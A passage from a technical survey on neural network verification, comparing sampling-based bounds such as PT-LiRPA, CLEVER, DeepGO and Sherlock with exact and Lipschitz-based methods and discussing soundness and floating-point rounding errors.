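|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST, 2 layers, tanh | 0.0183 | 0.0292 | 0.0230 | 0.0295 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, tanh | 0.0124 | 0.0136 | 0.0129 | 0.0257 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
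| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

PT-LiRPA's radius is up to 3.62 times CROWN's. It is almost the same as PROVEN's on the two-layer networks, and smaller than smoothing's on the seven-layer network. PT-LiRPA's gain is smaller over newer methods related to CROWN, which already have tighter ranges. On three MNIST networks, its radii are 1.4 to 1.9 times those of α-CROWN, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN.

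The columns measure different things. CROWN's radius is certain. PROVEN's radius applies to random perturbations, and its figures come from the original paper because the code was unavailable. Smoothing certifies the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and its standard guarantee is for Euclidean distance.

A larger certified radius is always better if the verifier is sound, but with PT-LiRPA it may be either an improvement or an error. A method that underestimates ranges can certify a radius larger than the image's true largest safe radius. Attacking each image at an ε slightly smaller than its certified radius would test for this, since a single success would refute the certificate. The published comparison gives no attack radii. The exact solver that Marzari and colleagues ran on the two-layer ReLU network could also have determined the true radii there.

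### Results on competition problems

The last experiment adds PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and runs it on four sets of problems from the 2022 and 2023 competitions:

| Problems | α,β-CROWN: safe, unsafe, undecided | Time | With PT-LiRPA: safe, unsafe, undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one property | 42, 3, 0 | 26 s | 42, 3, 0 | 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 15, 17, 0 | 90 s | 15, 17, 0 | 92 s |
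| CIFAR-10, uneven lighting | 69, 1, 2 | 1,554 s | 71, 1, 0 | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 15, 3, 6 | 1,430 s | 21, 3, 0 | 426 s |

On the image problems, PT-LiRPA classified as safe all eight cases that α,β-CROWN had left undecided, and it took less than a third of the time. Marzari and colleagues write that this sacrifices only 0.01% of confidence, but their stated confidence of 99% leaves a 1% chance of error.

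Agreement on the other questions is weak evidence of soundness. A bound that is too tight can cause a wrong verdict only if the property is false. α,β-CROWN had already proved 141 of the properties true, so PT-LiRPA could not wrongly declare those safe. The algorithm starts with a PGD attack, which probably found most of the counterexamples to the 24 false properties before the sampled ranges could affect the verdict. A test of soundness needs false properties whose counterexamples PGD misses, such as the ones Zhou and colleagues planted in *SoundnessBench*.

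### Why short ranges can still give a true bound

In the test with an exact solver, PT-LiRPA's output bounds were correct, although its hidden ranges may well have been too short. Sampling affects only the hidden ranges. In the last step, the verifier computes the exact minimum of a linear function of the input over the whole box, including corners that no sample came near.

If no ReLU switches over the box, the network is linear there. Every sampled range then lies on the correct side of zero, so every line is exact and the final bound is the true minimum, however short the ranges are. Sampling the output directly with hundreds of inputs would cover about a tenth of its range. This is a good reason to combine sampling with linear bounds instead of applying de Haan's interval to the output alone.

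The last step can also hide errors. In the toy network, let the upper end of z₃'s range be 21 instead of 22, and let the first-layer ranges be exact. The backward pass gives

f ≥ −1.105x₁ − 0.553x₂ − 29.29.

The inequality is false at the input (2, 1.5), where the right-hand side is −32.3 but f is −33. The verifier reports the minimum of the right-hand side over the box, which is −33.2 at the corner (2, 3), and this is still a true lower bound on f.

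How much error this can absorb depends on the network. If the sampled ranges shrink towards a single point, every neuron looks stable and the verifier replaces the network with its linear approximation at the centre of the box. The lower bound becomes

f(x₀) − ε Σ|∂f/∂xᵢ|,

with the derivatives taken at x₀. This is the value that a single gradient step would reach if the network really were linear. It is a reasonable estimate for small ε, but it isn't a bound. In the toy network it gives 6 − 2 · 7 = −8, and the true minimum is −33.

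With hundreds of inputs, random sampling misses most unstable neurons. Under the assumptions used earlier for 1,000 samples, almost nine in ten unstable neurons still look stable after 350,000 samples. The certified radius then comes close to the ε at which a gradient attack should start to succeed. The correction reduces this radius by an amount that depends on p and the exponent.

### CLEVER and gradient masking

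*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, an earlier method that applies extreme value theory to gradients instead of neuron values. It estimates how large a perturbation a classifier can withstand. If Σ|∂f/∂xᵢ| never exceeds L in the region, then changing each input by at most ε cannot lower f by more than εL, so the label cannot change if ε is less than f(x₀)/L.

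CLEVER estimates L from samples. It computes the gradient at many random inputs and keeps the largest gradient norm from each batch. It then fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima and uses that upper end as L. Like PT-LiRPA's correction, this extrapolates to a maximum that none of the samples reached. The fit assumes a smooth distribution, but the gradient of a ReLU network is constant on each linear piece, so in the toy network Σ|∂f/∂xᵢ| takes only the values 0, 7, 18 and 41.

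Ian Goodfellow objected to CLEVER in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). *Gradient masking* means that a network's gradients are uninformative although small changes to the input can still change its answer. For example, a network might first round each pixel to one of a few levels. Its output is then constant except at jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero, the estimate of L is zero, and the estimated safe perturbation is infinite. Gradient attacks fail on such a network for the same reason. Goodfellow's broader point was that attacks overestimate the perturbation needed to fool a network, and that an estimated lower bound can too.

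A network with jumps has no finite L, so the theorem behind CLEVER doesn't apply to it. Weng and colleagues replied with a practical remedy in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), which replaces the step that has no useful derivative with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Attackers had already used this technique to defeat defences that mask gradients. The remedy works if the evaluator knows which step masks the gradient and can find a good substitute for it.

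PT-LiRPA samples values instead of gradients, so rounding the pixels would not cause this error in its estimates. But both methods give wrong estimates for a ReLU that is active on only 3 in 10 billion inputs, because almost every sample gives the same value of f and a gradient of zero.

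## Closing the gap with Lipschitz constants and exact solvers

Samples don't show what a neuron does between the sampled points. A verifier can close this gap with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the neuron's value can change, or with an exact solver that searches the rest of the region. The samples are still useful in both cases, but the guarantee comes from a separate step, just as DualApp's guarantee for its lines comes from checking them against the outer range.

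### Padding a grid of samples

A function on the input box has the *Lipschitz constant* L if changing every input by at most h changes its value by at most Lh. For a neuron in a ReLU network, the largest value of Σ|∂z/∂xᵢ| over the box is such a constant. Now take a grid for which every point of the box lies within h of some grid point in each coordinate. Running the network on the grid gives a certain upper bound:

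maximum of z ≤ (largest value on the grid) + Lh.

The minimum works the same way. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) states this bound for Euclidean distance.

In the toy network, the gradient of z₃ is (14, −4), (8, 4), (6, −8) or zero, depending on which first-layer ReLUs are on, so L = 18. A 4 × 4 grid over the two inputs gives h = 0.5. The values of z₃ on this grid run from −29 to 15, and padding both ends by Lh = 9 gives the outer range [−38, 24]. The upper bound of 24 is tighter than the 28 from interval propagation and the 24.5 from CROWN with a well-chosen α. The lower bound is looser than the −36 from interval propagation, but a verifier can take the tighter bound at each end, which gives [−36, 24]. With that range, the backward pass gives a proof that f never drops below −37.2.

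The grid can also bound f directly. The Lipschitz constant of f is 41, and the smallest value of f at the 36 grid points is −26⅓. Subtracting 41/3 gives a lower bound of −40.

A box with d inputs and radius ε needs (ε/h)ᵈ grid points. To keep the padding down to Δ, the spacing must satisfy h = Δ/L, so the number of points is

(Lε/Δ)ᵈ.

Reducing the padding to a tenth of Lε takes a grid of 100 points with two inputs and 10 billion with ten. The grid is for neurons whose gradient changes inside the box, since one point is enough for a linear neuron. The neuron in the ten-input example has the value −9 at the centre and L = 10, so adding the padding to the centre value gives 1, its true maximum.

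The bound also depends on a valid L, which has to come from a proof because an estimate from sampled gradients, like CLEVER's, may be too small. One simple valid constant is the product of each layer's largest row sum of absolute weights. For the toy network's output this is 7 · 6 · 3 = 126, about three times the best constant. The grid then has to be about three times finer, which takes about nine times as many points with two inputs and about 75,000 times as many with ten.

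For systems that evolve over time, the count also grows with the length of the simulation. The number of balls Liu and colleagues use to cover the reachable set of an n-dimensional system grows as e^(nLT), where T is the simulation length and L bounds how fast the dynamics change from one state to another. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) replaces L with a one-sided constant, which measures only how fast trajectories move apart. It adds that a full error guarantee requires a separate bound on how far the estimate extends beyond the true set.

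### Padding random samples

Theorem 3.5 of PT-LiRPA applies a Lipschitz constant to random samples. Let L now refer to Euclidean distance. Any sample within Δ/L of the point where a neuron reaches its minimum has a value within Δ of that minimum. Marzari and colleagues conclude that n uniform samples come within Δ of the minimum with probability at least

1 − exp(−nV(Δ/L)ᵈ),

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.

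The proof uses the ball's volume as the probability of hitting it, but that probability is the ball's share of the box, so the volume must be divided by (2ε)ᵈ. Part of the ball may also lie outside the box. If the minimum is at a corner, only 1/2ᵈ of a small ball is inside. With both corrections, the bound for Δ ≤ εL is

1 − exp(−nV(Δ/(4εL))ᵈ).

The printed formula cannot be right in general, because its value changes when pixels are measured from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. It still holds for errors up to εL when ε is at most 1/4, because the box is then small enough to more than offset the missing part of the ball. The toy network has ε = 2, which makes the exponent 64 times too large. In Marzari and colleagues' example, 10,000 samples missed the minimum of z₂ by 0.09. The printed formula gives at most a 1 in 26,000 chance of missing by that much, but the actual chance is about 81%.

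Even with the corrected theorem, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with d. Marzari and colleagues say the bound may be too loose to be useful in high dimensions, and use their extreme-value correction instead.

*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) adds padding to the earlier method of Lew and Pavone, which guaranteed only convergence. The new method takes the convex hull of the sampled outputs and extends it by a distance p in every direction. For a single neuron, this extends the sampled range by p at both ends.

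Their proof covers the boundary of the input region with D balls of radius p/(2L). If every ball's centre has a sample within p/(2L), every boundary point is within p/L of a sample, and so its output is within p of a sampled output. Let Λ be the smallest probability that one sample lands close enough to a given boundary point. Then M samples fail with probability at most

D(1 − Λ)ᴹ.

One of their experiments uses a controller with two layers of five neurons and a two-dimensional state. With L = 1 and p = 0.02, they calculate that 1,400 samples on the boundary give a set that contains all reachable states with probability at least 99.99%. This is consistent with a boundary of total length 2, divided into 100 segments of length 0.02. The samples all miss any given segment with probability 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰, so the probability that they miss at least one of the 100 segments is below 0.0001.

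The theorem assumes that the boundary of the output set comes from the boundary of the input region. A two-neuron network can break this assumption. Let

z = −ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

This is −|x|, so it reaches its maximum of 0 in the middle of the region. At both boundary points, z is −1, so padding by 0.02 gives a range that ends at −0.98. Covering the whole region instead of its boundary removes the assumption but takes more samples.

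Lew and colleagues compared their method with ReachLP, a formal method that bounds the controller's outputs with certainty. ReachLP's sets grew looser over time and became tight only after it split the initial states into parts, which took much longer. Lew and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantee is probabilistic and relies on knowing L. They also applied the method to more complex models, but without a finite-sample guarantee.

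### DeepGO

A uniform grid wastes runs on inputs where the neuron's value is far below its maximum. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) present DeepGO, a tool that places each new sample where the Lipschitz bound allows the highest value.

With one input, two neighbouring samples p and q limit the maximum between them to

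(z(p) + z(q))/2 + K(q − p)/2,

where K is a valid Lipschitz constant. Drawn over the whole interval, these limits look like the teeth of a saw. DeepGO runs the network under the highest tooth, replaces that tooth with two lower ones, and stops when the highest tooth is within a chosen tolerance of the best value found.

The edge x₁ = 2 of the toy network's box shows how quickly this can work. There z₃ rises with slope 4 until x₂ = 1.5, where it reaches 22, and then falls with slope −4. With K = 5, the search goes as follows:

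| Runs | New input x₂ | z₃ at the new input | Best value so far | Certain upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 and 3 | 12 and 16 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 22.8 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 20.64 | 21.6 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 21.44 | 21.6 | 22.12 |

When there are several inputs, DeepGO nests these searches. The outer search varies the first input, and each of its evaluations is a complete search over the remaining inputs. The tolerances of the levels add up, so the error grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. But the number of runs grows exponentially, since a search that takes k runs with one input takes about kᵈ runs with d inputs. An adaptive version reduces the number of runs by working on the most promising subproblems first.

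Ruan and colleagues tested DeepGO on seven convolutional networks with up to 19 layers. They reduced MNIST images to 14 × 14 pixels and let eight chosen pixels take any value from 0 to 1. For one image of a 0, the network's confidence in the correct label stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%, so no setting of those eight pixels changes the predicted label. The method needs only runs of the network and a Lipschitz constant, so it works with any common type of layer, and extra neurons only make each run slower. But the test varied only eight of the 196 pixels, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) names the number of varied inputs as the method's main restriction.

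One option in DeepGO undermines the guarantee. A smaller K makes the search faster, so Ruan and colleagues propose estimating it during the search, as the steepest slope between neighbouring samples times a factor slightly above 1. They argue that this does not affect convergence, because the estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit. But the search stops after finitely many runs, and if K is too small, it may never place samples where the function is steep. Consider

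z = 10(ReLU(x − 0.6) − 2ReLU(x − 0.7) + ReLU(x − 0.8))

for x between 0 and 1. This function is zero except for a peak of height 1 at x = 0.7. A search that starts at the two ends finds 0 at both, estimates K as 0 and stops immediately with a maximum of 0. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same estimate. With a proven constant the range is certain, but with an estimated one it is not.

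### Sherlock

An exact solver avoids the need for a Lipschitz constant. Sherlock, a tool by Dutta, Jha and colleagues, in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, alternates between a gradient search and a mixed-integer solver. To find the maximum of an output within a tolerance δ, it does the following:

1. Start at a random input and improve it by gradient ascent. Call the value reached v.
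2. Ask the solver for any input with a value of at least v + δ.
3. If the solver finds one, continue the gradient search from there.
4. If the solver proves that none exists, return v + δ as the upper bound.

Each round raises v by at least δ, so a search that starts at v₀ ends after at most (v* − v₀)/δ rounds, rounded up, where v* is the true maximum. The returned bound is at least v*, because the solver has ruled out any higher value, and at most v* + δ, because v comes from a real input.

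The gradient search takes longer steps than PGD. As long as no ReLU switches, the network is linear, so a linear program can find the best input with the current on/off pattern. In the toy network, both first-layer ReLUs are on at the centre and z₃ = 14x₁ − 4x₂. A single linear program finds the best input that keeps them on, (2, 1.5), where z₃ = 22. This is the true maximum, while a full gradient step reaches only 12. With δ = 0.05, one solver call then proves that z₃ never reaches 22.05.

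The solver also helps when the gradient search gets stuck. A search for the minimum of f can stop at (0, −1), where f = 0 and the gradient is zero. The solver then looks for an input with f ≤ −0.05. One linear program started from any such input leads to (2, 1.5), where f = −33. A second solver call proves that f stays above −33.05.

To describe a ReLU to the solver, Dutta and colleagues give each neuron a variable t that is either 0 or 1, and require its output a to satisfy

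a ≥ z, a ≥ 0, a ≤ z + Mt, a ≤ M(1 − t).

With t = 0 these constraints force a = z, and with t = 1 they force a = 0. The constant M must be at least as large as the absolute value of any value the neuron takes. If M is too small, the constraints exclude real inputs, and an infeasible result from the solver proves nothing. Sherlock therefore gets M from interval propagation. An exact solver still needs an outer range, and using an inner range would make it unsound.

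All 16 networks in the main experiment have two or three inputs. These are the processor times on a single core for four of the five largest:

| Layers | Neurons | Sherlock | Solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2,292 | 8 min | 1 h 1 min |
| 19 | 3,057 | 1 h 7 min | 15 h 1 min |
| 24 | 3,822 | 5 h 57 min | timeout |
| 127 | 6,845 | 3.5 min | timeout |

The number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network was easy because the first gradient search happened to find the maximum and the solver confirmed it without splitting. On the smaller networks, the solver was often faster without the gradient search, though it took little time either way.

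*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, includes tests on random networks with ten inputs and five layers of 50 neurons. Sherlock solved 99 of 100 within 20 minutes each when only 5% of the weights were nonzero, but none when half were. Another example uses an image network with 350 hidden neurons and varies a block of 5 × 10 pixels. The score for the correct label, 5, stayed between 9.62 and 13.4, and no other label's score exceeded 5.71, which proves that varying these pixels cannot change the label.

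Ruan and colleagues report that DeepGO was on average 36 times as fast as Sherlock on six networks with two inputs. However, they trained their own networks and copied Sherlock's times from the 2017 version of the Sherlock paper instead of running the tool. They list the input region as [0, 10]² and Sherlock's computer as a 23-core workstation, while the 2017 version lists [−1, 1]² and a laptop with three cores. Sherlock's tolerance was also ten times stricter. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which tool is faster.

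### Inner bounds in branch and bound

The mixed-integer solver inside Sherlock uses inner and outer bounds too. It first lets every t take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program whose maximum is an outer bound. It then splits the problem in two by fixing one t at 0 in one part and at 1 in the other. The solver discards every part whose outer bound is no higher than the inner bound, which is the best value found on a real input. Sherlock's gradient search helps by finding a good inner bound early, which saves the solver work.

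The toy network needs only two splits to prove that the maximum of z₃ is 22. Suppose gradient search has already found 22, and the verifier recomputes the range of z₁ for each part:

| Part | Outer bound on z₃ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| z₂ ≤ 0 | 22 | discard |
| z₂ ≥ 0 | 24.5 | split on z₁ |
| z₂ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≥ 0 | 22 | discard |
| z₂ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≤ 0 | 0 | discard |

No part can exceed 22, and the input (2, 1.5) reaches it. If the verifier had only the value 16 from the four corners, it could not yet discard the first part.

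In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. A better inner bound does not change this, although a better outer bound can reduce the number of unstable neurons.

### Fitting lines to samples, then checking them

Sampling can also help find lines that bound an activation function. According to Marzari and colleagues, these methods use sampling and linear programming to find candidate lines for functions such as GeLU and Swish, then certify them with an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once. LinSyn, by Brandon Paulsen and Chao Wang (2022), works this way. It needs only the function's formula, so nobody has to derive lines by hand for each new activation function.

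For example, suppose we sample the sigmoid on [−2, 3] at the six whole numbers from −2 to 3. Of the lines that lie on or above all six points, the one with the smallest total gap passes through the points at −2 and 1 and has slope 0.204. Just to the left of 1, the sigmoid rises above this line by up to 0.0003, so we raise the line by that amount to make it a valid upper bound on the whole interval. The raised line is almost the same as DualApp's fallback line, the tangent at 0.92.

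A padded grid can do this check. The gap between the sigmoid and the line changes by at most 0.159 per unit of z, so 400 grid points bound the largest violation to within 0.001. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but this function has only one input, and even the products of two neurons in LSTMs have only two. The size of the network affects only how many lines the verifier needs.

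Solving a new problem for every neuron still takes time. Paulsen and Wang's *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification* (2022) moves most of this work ahead of verification. It learns from examples a function that takes a neuron's range and returns a line. Learning doesn't guarantee that these lines are valid bounds, so the method uses rigorous global optimization to bound the largest violation and shifts the lines to correct for it. The learning and optimization are needed only once per activation function.

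DeepG, from *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019), applies the same idea to rotations and other geometric changes of an image. Rotating an image changes every pixel, but all the changes depend on one angle. DeepG samples angles, fits linear bounds to each pixel's value, and uses a Lipschitz constant to find how far the bounds must shift to hold for every angle in between. An ordinary verifier then propagates the resulting set of images through the network. The fitting and checking involve hundreds of pixels but only one or a few parameters, so the computation grows with the number of transformations combined. The size of network DeepG can handle depends mainly on the verifier.

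### Rounding errors

All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The 36-point grid gives the lower bound −26⅓ − 13⅔ = −40. Neither fraction has an exact binary representation, so rounding in the last digit can determine whether a verifier accepts this as a proof that f ≥ −40. A rounding error would do no harm here because the actual minimum is −33, but it matters when the true extreme lies at the threshold. For example, in Soltanalian's network for 3-SAT, a formula with a solution gives a maximum of exactly m/3.

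*Directed rounding* solves this problem by rounding the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, use it in JET (2026), a solver that runs on graphics processors. JET propagates intervals forwards from the inputs and backwards from the violated property, then runs the network at the midpoint of the remaining box. If the midpoint is not a counterexample, JET halves the box along its widest input and repeats. It returns "unknown" if any box shrinks to a width of 10⁻⁶ without an answer.

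Tsao and Talbot also show that Gurobi, the commercial solver that Sherlock uses, does not return exact solutions. On a system of equations with sines and cosines, three of the six numbers it returned lay outside intervals that IBEX, a solver with directed rounding, guarantees to contain a solution. However, the differences are only about 10⁻¹⁴, and the problem does not involve a neural network. Wrongly reporting that no such input exists would be a more serious error than returning an inexact solution.

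They then tested current verifiers on nine questions from the 2025 competition, with attacks switched off and a five-minute limit. α,β-CROWN declared the property true on two questions that have counterexamples. It made one of these errors on both CPU and GPU, and the other only on CPU. The GPU version of PyRAT made the same mistake on both questions. Tsao and Talbot attribute these errors to rounding, but they did not repeat the calculations at higher precision, so a bug remains possible. In the competition, with attacks switched on, α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on this benchmark.

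JET gave no wrong answers but solved only two of the nine questions. PyRAT's CPU version, which supports directed rounding, solved one. Switching rounding modes on a CPU is slow. PyRAT's GPU version relies on PyTorch, which offers no control over rounding.

Bounds computed with directed rounding hold for exact arithmetic and for any run that performs the same operations in the same order and precision. A deployed network may add its terms in a different order, and in floating-point arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differs from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect such differences and behave differently after deployment. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.
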